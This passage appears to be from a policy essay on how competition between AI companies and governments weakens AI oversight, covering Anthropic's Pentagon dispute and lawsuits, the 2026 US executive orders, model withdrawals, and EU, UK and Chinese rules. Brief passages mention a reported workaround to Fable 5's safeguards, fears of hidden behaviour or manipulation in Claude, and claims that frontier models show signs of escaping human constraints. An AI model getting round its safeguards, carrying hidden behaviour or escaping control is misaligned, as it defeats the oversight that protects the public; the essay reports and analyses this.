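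OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons less than Anthropic's terms would have. It prohibits using AI in weapons without human control only where another rule already requires that control. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, last updated in 2023, that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. OpenAI said its contract fixed the rules in force when it signed, so a later policy change would not loosen the limit. Even if that is right, the rules of early 2026 allow weapons that Anthropic's terms would have excluded.

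OpenAI's revised wording on surveillance comes closer. It covers the deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data that the government has bought, one of Amodei's main worries. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. However, the word "intentional" leaves room for the government to collect information about Americans while watching somebody else. The clause also refers to applicable law, so people could dispute what it adds to that law.

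OpenAI accepted weaker wording but argued that its technical controls protected the public better than a list of forbidden uses. It would keep its own safeguards in place, involve staff with security clearances, and run the models in the cloud, which makes them harder to build into a drone. The argument is serious because Anthropic had no way to detect a breach of its limits. But a model in the cloud can still help select targets for weapons elsewhere, and outsiders can't check how well the safeguards work on a classified network.

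In an internal memorandum that The Information published and Lin's order quotes, Amodei called the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his judgement should be discounted somewhat, but the deal's published wording supports part of it.

Google's reported terms are the weakest of the three. The phrase "should not be used" reads more like a statement of shared intent than a prohibition, and requiring Google to help adjust filters could remove the technical protection too. Google said it remained committed to the view that AI should not do either of these things without appropriate human oversight.

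### Who should set the limits?

The government's central argument is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, not an unelected executive like Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that such decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. On this view, Congress and the courts already restrict surveillance and the use of force, and a private supplier that adds its own restrictions is making a decision that belongs to the public.

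Michael also told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He worried that an officer facing incoming missiles might have only minutes to decide, too little time to wait for the company to answer. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it.

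Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, put the case more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he was concerned about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of an essential system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Critics reasonably asked why the Pentagon then refused to put this in a contract. It could answer that the two sides might define the terms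 differently, and that a contract would give a company grounds to dispute the definitions during a war.

Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a say over particular operations. It had stated in advance what its product was not fit for and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An aircraft maker similarly sets a maximum load without directing the air force's operations.

That comparison works for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic knew more than its customer about how often Claude made mistakes. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic's main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology. In a democracy that is a judgement for legislators, so the government's argument is stronger against the surveillance limit. Secrecy weakens that argument, because the executive often decides what counts as lawful in secret programmes, and years may pass before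 a court or the public can challenge its decision.

Both sides also argued that AI is unreliable. Anthropic said that nobody could trust Claude to choose whom to kill, and the Pentagon said that nobody could look inside Claude and rule out hidden behaviour. If the Pentagon is right, that is also a reason for caution about autonomous weapons.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. It won in one and lost in the other.

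The case before Judge Lin in California concerned a law that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. She suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond, and had not shown that the company met the law's definition of a risk.

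Judge Lin's reasons addressed the government's claim that it feared sabotage. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they use it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models of its kind, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only remaining argument. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

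The case in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, which covers manipulation by any person, not only an adversary. In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war.

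On 25 September the same judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product, but the majority gave the Pentagon more room to judge the risk for itself.

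On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

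By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and with contractors whose work is unrelated to defence.

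### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

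The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. The government also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. The refusal won Anthropic admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend.

Other companies could not count on the same outcome. Several trade associations told Lin their members feared similar treatment without warning or a hearing. A smaller supplier might not survive months of litigation, so its reviewers would find it harder to recommend a limit that a military customer dislikes. By also threatening a supplier's other business, the government made refusal far more expensive than losing one contract.

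The Pentagon soon had replacements for Anthropic's Claude models. On 31 August it announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini on its AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The systems that lost Claude included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018.

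Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of uses that its reviewers considered unsafe, but did not keep out other companies' AI. It may have had a smaller effect on OpenAI, which tightened its wording on surveillance after people compared the two companies' positions. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use less capable models, or try to compel the companies by law. Because they accepted broader terms, he could keep his clause and still get frontier AI.

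## Governments that relax oversight to keep up

Governments decide whether anyone outside a company examines an AI model before its release. Fear of falling behind another country can weaken this outside review, much as fear of falling behind a competitor weakens review inside a company. A government can repeal a duty to report test results, make a compulsory check voluntary, postpone a law, or reassign its testers to look for other dangers.

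Some oversight rules delay developers much more than others. Reporting the results of finished tests takes little time, but a waiting period can delay a release by months. Fear of falling behind rivals may therefore be a good reason to shorten a waiting period but a poor reason to drop a reporting requirement.

### The United States drops a reporting duty

In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The order also required frontier developers to share their safety test results with the federal government, but it gave officials no new authority to block a release.

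Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. According to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), he saw the reporting duty as a threat that could slow innovation and cede the American lead to China. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

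The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), justified the change on the grounds that Biden's requirements would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". Neither document mentions China or estimates how much time the reports took. Developers could still share their results voluntarily, but the government gave up its right to see them, probably for a very small gain in speed.

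Biden's administration had also created the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to limit anyone.

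Most of the testing continues. CAISI still makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks include assessing the AI of America's adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Discrimination and other everyday harms to users are not on the department's list of CAISI's tasks. CAISI now has to look for faults in American models and also defend their makers abroad, which gives it a reason to play those faults down.

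People disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The list of tasks gives both views some support, since CAISI kept the main tests but now runs them partly to help American companies compete.

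In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which covered the whole government. Trump's foreword argued that American dominance was a matter of national security because "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". The plan told the White House budget office to lead a government-wide effort to "identify, revise, or repeal regulations" that hindered AI, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. National Law Review's *Winning the Race* (2025) contrasts this with Biden's emphasis on reducing risk, civil rights, equity and the oversight of advanced models. The plan kept CAISI's evaluations of national security risks, so ethics teams' work lost more official support than safety teams' work.

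### The phone calls of May 2026

The US government became more interested in testing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way.

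Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, describes the lobbying that came first. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, reportedly told officials that week that he would not oppose the order. He then telephoned the president and argued against it. Press accounts attribute a chain of predictions to him:

1. A voluntary review would turn into a licensing system in practice.
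2. A later administration could easily make it compulsory.
3. Licensing would slow the release of American models.
4. China would take the lead.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order. Trump then told reporters that he disliked parts of the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way.

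This is a well-documented case of lobbying that invokes a foreign rival, because the president gave the lobbyists' argument as his own reason on the same day. It is less certain that the argument changed his mind. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and departments were also fighting over who should run the tests. He may have used the China argument as a respectable reason for a delay he already wanted.

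The argument is useful to companies because it lets them present their own loss as the country's. A developer that objects to a 90-day wait because it would lose sales is asking for a favour, but if it warns that China would benefit, it presents the delay as a national danger. Officials can check how long a review takes, but they can't easily check a forecast about a foreign competitor, and the companies know more about the technology than officials do. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

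The industry is divided in its lobbying, however. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Anthropic was paying for an opposing fund.

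The cancelled draft was mild and, as Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. They accept that it had drawbacks. A developer that took part would launch later than one that didn't, CAISI might struggle to keep up (companies had once released six models in three months), and officials would help choose which "trusted partners" got early access. They think the cyber danger justified accepting these drawbacks. They also warn that without settled rules, the government would improvise under pressure when something went wrong.

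### Thirty days instead of ninety

Trump signed a later version of the order on 2 June, twelve days after refusing to sign the first. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) keeps the first version's disclaimer about licensing. It offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

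The administration did not publicly explain the shorter period. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, suggests that a longer one might have seemed too burdensome in such a competitive industry. Thirty days include 20 to 22 weekdays, which just meets the EU code's standard for most evaluations, so the time may be enough for the one danger the order covers. The order does not cover biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control or bias. The White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

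Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". PPC Land (2026) also wrote that the structure closely resembled the requirement Trump had revoked 17 months before. The new arrangement is weaker because developers can decline, but it goes further in one respect: officials can use the model itself, whereas Biden's order required companies to hand over the results of their own tests.

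### Two models withdrawn at short notice

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took the much more forceful step of barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers.

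Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to a letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rivalry between states had led the government to stop a release, which is the opposite of what the three-step claim predicts.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a workaround, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be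 able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check the company's account.

The US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory.

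Within six weeks, people had cited foreign rivals as a reason to reject a voluntary review, to force the withdrawal of two models, and to object to that withdrawal. Fear of a rival state does not always reduce control, but it seems to make officials ask whether an enemy could use a model and pay less attention to whether the model treats its ordinary users well. The June directive also lacked most of what makes a review useful. It came after release, with no published threshold and no stated way for the company to satisfy it.

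Secrecy has continued. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finished its framework for early access in August but declined to publish it. The liberal think tank calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that in October outsiders could not say for certain which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments. Sacks had predicted that a voluntary review would turn into licensing, and he may have been right. But the government used existing export powers to withdraw Anthropic's models, so cancelling the order would not have prevented the withdrawal.

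That autumn Trump both played down the risks of AI and accepted some precautions against them. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). Three weeks later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over models, and asked Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

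### Britain changes a name, Europe proposes a delay

In 2023 Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, the first government institute for testing frontier models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers presented the change as a way to protect the public and support economic growth, and did not argue that a foreign country would otherwise win.

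The renaming is therefore weak evidence that fear of a rival state reduced review. Britain did narrow its tests to security four months before the United States narrowed its own. Another body, such as the equality or data protection regulator, now has to deal with bias in a hiring system. Government researchers still test frontier models, and their work on GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 shows that they can find serious problems.

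By late 2026 the British government sounded more worried. In a speech on 30 November, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of it. But he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Waiting for other countries to agree avoids putting a country's own companies at a disadvantage, but it leaves testing voluntary in the meantime.

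The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, came into force in August 2024. Its bans on some uses of AI took effect in February 2025, followed in August 2025 by its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that select job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to take effect in August 2026.

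In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. The second argument drew heavily on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. The original date would stand unless the European Parliament and the member states approved the change.

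Some delay may make the eventual review better, because a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the Commission also cited competitiveness, which is a reason to want less review whether or not the standards are finished. Under the proposal, job applicants and borrowers would wait up to 16 months longer for protection. It did not change when developers of the largest models had to start assessing severe risks. The Commission also confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos (PPC Land).

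### What China requires

China's AI rules are stricter than America's in one respect, though American officials often describe China as the less careful competitor. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company whose service can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public.

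| Place | Before a new chatbot reaches the public | Can the government stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Voluntary access for officials, if the model has advanced cyber abilities | In practice, yes, through export controls |
| European Union | The developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute | It has no general power to do so |
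| China | A compulsory security assessment and registration | Yes, by withholding registration |

The comparison makes China's review of AI look better than it is in some ways. Much of the assessment is political censorship, since services must uphold "core socialist values". The rules also require companies to prevent discrimination and protect personal data. But they exempt research and any service that the Chinese public can't use, so a developer could build a dangerous model for its own staff or foreign customers without passing this review. Still, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders while seeking approval for their public services at home, which is evidence against the idea that compulsory review always makes companies fall behind.

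China also plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, its economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

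An essay in a party journal is good evidence of what the leadership will let people discuss, but not of what happens in Chinese laboratories. The planned laws don't exist yet. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, suspects that China has shown interest in safeguards "largely to dull the U.S. edge".

### Is China running the same race?

Many American officials and executives describe a race to reach AGI or superintelligence first and then dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined it. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not see Chinese leaders publicly talking or acting as if they were trying to reach superintelligence before the Americans. They quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost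 entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

China's published plans mostly concern the adoption of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government can compete fiercely for that goal without trying to build a superhuman mind. Some Chinese companies have more ambitious aims. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's destination, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of artificial superintelligence as a goal.

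China is clearly competing with the United States, and Goldstein believes it is determined to erase the American advantage in computing power. There is much less evidence that its government is racing towards superintelligence. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret programme, but an American official who cites one as a reason to abolish a review should have to offer some evidence that it exists.

The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 there under certain conditions. If a few weeks of testing could end the country's lead, selling China the chips to catch up would be a far bigger mistake. Rendall and colleagues read the chip sales as a sign that Washington has not fully adopted a racing posture. The sales may also mean that officials give more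 weight to competition with China when a company wants less regulation than when it wants to export.

The belief that a rival is racing can start a race. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is rushing towards superintelligence to dominate them, they have a reason to rush too. The same thing happened with Alder and Birch when one believed a false rumour about the other's testing.

In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders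 had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government's written statement included that agreement. So far the talks have given neither side a way to check how carefully the other tests its models, and each would need to know that before it could worry less about the race.

### Would losing be an ethical failure?

Supporters of relaxed oversight can argue for it on ethical grounds. They can claim that the country that leads in AI will shape how the world uses it, and that a careless or authoritarian state would use it to spy on and control people. If they are right, a review that lets such a state take the lead could cause more harm than it prevents. These supporters may still care about safety, but they think reviewers consider the harm a model might do and overlook the harm of falling behind.

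In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He said the country could use part of its lead to do safety research at the critical moment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead does allow the leader to take more care.

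Rendall and colleagues raise several objections. The leading country has to choose to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. China might attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home as easily as one abroad. Which country builds the first superintelligent system also matters little if nobody can control it.

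The last objection matters most to anyone who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. It is weaker against the ordinary version of the argument, in which states compete for better weapons, surveillance and industry, and AI stays under human control. In that version, falling behind an authoritarian state would be a real loss. How much ethical review contributes to that loss depends on how long the review takes and what has to wait for it.

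Suppose American developers are six months ahead and release a new model every four months, the average interval that Goldstein gives, and that officials examine each model for 30 days before release. If developers keep building the next model during the examination, each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, and the American lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If all work on the next model had to stop during each examination, each cycle would take five months instead of four, and the lead would be gone after six cycles, or two and a half years. Under the June order, the government asks only for access before release, so the lead would shrink by about a month, or less if the company runs its own tests during the same period.

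The argument for relaxing oversight to keep up is fairly strong against long, repeated halts that bind only one country, but weak against most of the oversight governments have actually given up. Biden's reporting requirement did not make developers wait, and checking a hiring tool for bias does not help China build a better model. The June withdrawal, by contrast, took two leading American models off the market for more than two weeks, yet the administration that ordered it did not regard that as giving up the race.

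A government can also improve safety without slowing down by sharing safety information with its rivals. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to research on controlling AI, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system.

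## Is competition the real cause?

When companies and governments shortened, moved or dropped a review, they often named a rival as the reason. The rival may have been the real reason, or a respectable excuse for something they wanted to do anyway. Telling the two apart requires knowing what they would have done without the rival, which nobody can observe directly.

### A study of four companies

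Frimpong's 2026 study, which introduced the term "ethics suppression", is the most direct attempt to connect competition with weaker review. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using only public documents: corporate policies, statements by executives and employees, journalism, academic work and policy reports. Frimpong sorted the evidence by hand under five headings: what ethics structures a company had, whether they could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure the company faced, whether staff could take a concern to someone able to act on it, and how much ethical influence survived.

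Frimpong describes five ways in which a review can lose influence:

1. Reviewers can advise but can't challenge or change a decision.
2. Faster development leaves less time for checks and discussion.
3. Leaders put speed and technical progress ahead of ethical concerns.
4. Engineering, legal, policy, security and other departments share responsibility, so nobody clearly has it.
5. The company displays commitments in public that carry little weight inside.

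All four companies had principles, committees and frameworks, and none openly rejected ethics. But Frimpong found that the reviewers at each company had more visibility than power, and that competition left them less time. Microsoft's long-established procedures did not remove this danger.

The list is a useful description of how review weakens, and most of the cases at these companies fit at least one item on it. But it does not establish that competition is responsible. Frimpong's four criteria for choosing companies included substantial competitive pressure and documented controversy or internal dissent, so the study selected for both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

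Suppose there are 20 AI companies, ten with many rivals and ten with few, and review has weakened at eight in each group. Competition makes no difference in this example, but a researcher who picks only four companies with many rivals and weakened review will find the two together every time. A fair test would also need companies whose review stayed strong under pressure, and companies with few rivals. Frimpong accepts that some organisations keep strong ethical authority under pressure, but examined none of them. The race experiment has a similar gap, because every player had a rival.

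It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Open conflict over ethics at Google and OpenAI supports it. Frimpong found less conflict at Microsoft but still concluded that even mature systems remain exposed.

Frimpong acknowledges that one person did all the coding, without interviews or internal records, and presents the result as a framework for further research. The reliance on published accounts may have exaggerated the role of competition, because journalists had been describing AI as a race for years and were likely to present a reorganisation as part of that race.

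### Layoffs, politics and personal quarrels

General layoffs would explain the loss of an ethics team if the team shrank at about the same rate as the rest of the company, but Microsoft's had already lost most of its members before the company-wide layoffs in which Microsoft closed it. Meta's decision to disband its Responsible Innovation team looks more like ordinary cost-cutting, because it came just after a fall in revenue. Competition and cost-cutting can both be causes, though, since losing customers to a rival gives a company a reason to cut costs.

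A coming share sale should affect only the company selling shares, and mostly near the date. It may explain part of OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026, when executives in charge of sales left too. It doesn't explain the end of the Superalignment team two years earlier well, and it can't explain what happened at Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose shares had traded for years. Anthropic announced a delay in training soon after its own share offering, so a sale doesn't always make a company rush.

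If political hostility to diversity work were the cause, it would hurt people who check for bias but not people who test for weapons risks. One would expect the effect to be strongest after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. This explanation fits government testing, since the American institute's new list of tasks that year left out discrimination. It fits the companies less well, because Microsoft, Meta and Google had broken up their main ethics teams by early 2024, and OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling advanced AI, which has little to do with diversity.

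If personal quarrels rather than competition pushed ethical review aside, the people who took over the work should have the same staff, resources and freedom as their predecessors. After Timnit Gebru left Google, the company put its responsible AI work under a new leader, which fits this explanation. But the dispute was also about whether managers could stop researchers from publishing criticism, and a new leader doesn't settle that. At OpenAI, the head of Superalignment had helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Figures for the team's computing power before and after his removal would help show how much that quarrel mattered, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

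A company that closes a team for doing poor work could point to what the team missed, and would normally give the job to someone better. An anonymous source made a similar complaint about the executives who left OpenAI in August 2026. Microsoft made no such complaint about its ethics team, which had correctly warned that an image generator could imitate living artists. Poor results can also come from weak support, because a safety team that can't get computing power will have less to show for its work.

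### What a monopolist would do

The profit motive is the hardest explanation to separate from competition. A company without rivals also saves money by employing fewer reviewers and earns revenue sooner by launching sooner. But a company with rivals can also lose customers to them if it delays a launch.

Suppose Heron, the invented model, would earn $10 million a month for 24 months before a newer model replaces it, and a proper review would delay the launch by a month. The delay would cost a monopolist $10 million. Now suppose a rival launches during that month and permanently takes a fifth of Heron's customers. Heron then earns $8 million a month for 23 months, or $184 million instead of $240 million, so the delay costs $56 million. If the review would save the company $30 million in lawsuits and repairs, the monopolist has a financial reason to do it, but the company with a rival does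 not. If the harm would fall entirely on outsiders who can't sue, neither company has a financial reason to do the review.

Competition should therefore do most damage to reviews that take time just before a launch. The profit motive alone can endanger a review that costs money or produces unwelcome findings, even if the review delays nothing. By this test, OpenAI's one-week evaluation of GPT-4o looks like an effect of competition, although the sources blamed a launch date and did not name a rival. The dispute over Gebru's paper looks more like an effect of the profit motive, because the paper delayed no product but criticised a technology important to Google's business.

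### What the dates show

Four of the best-known events happened before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the race that followed can't have caused them. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had left Google almost two years earlier, Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft had cut its ethics team that October. Frimpong nevertheless uses the two Google departures as evidence about competition.

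However, the rivalry began before ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and Microsoft's John Montgomery described pressure to move quickly in the October 2022 recording. The dates therefore rule out only the simplest account, that companies reviewed AI properly until ChatGPT appeared.

Comparing one company before and after a rival's launch helps isolate the effect of competition, because its owners, managers and profit motive stay roughly the same. Google hurried to release AI products only after ChatGPT appeared, which is good evidence that a rival changed its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that Google had been waiting because of ethical review, since the company depended on search advertising and so had a commercial reason not to offer a chatbot that might replace search.

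OpenAI's testing times also fit the competitive explanation, since they shrank as it gained serious rivals. But its products were earning far more by 2025 than when it tested GPT-4, so each week of delay would have cost it more even without those rivals.

### Restraint at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

If competition always defeated review, companies with strong rivals would never hold back. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI did.

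On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software with little or no human help. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. The company also set aside up to $100 million in free use.

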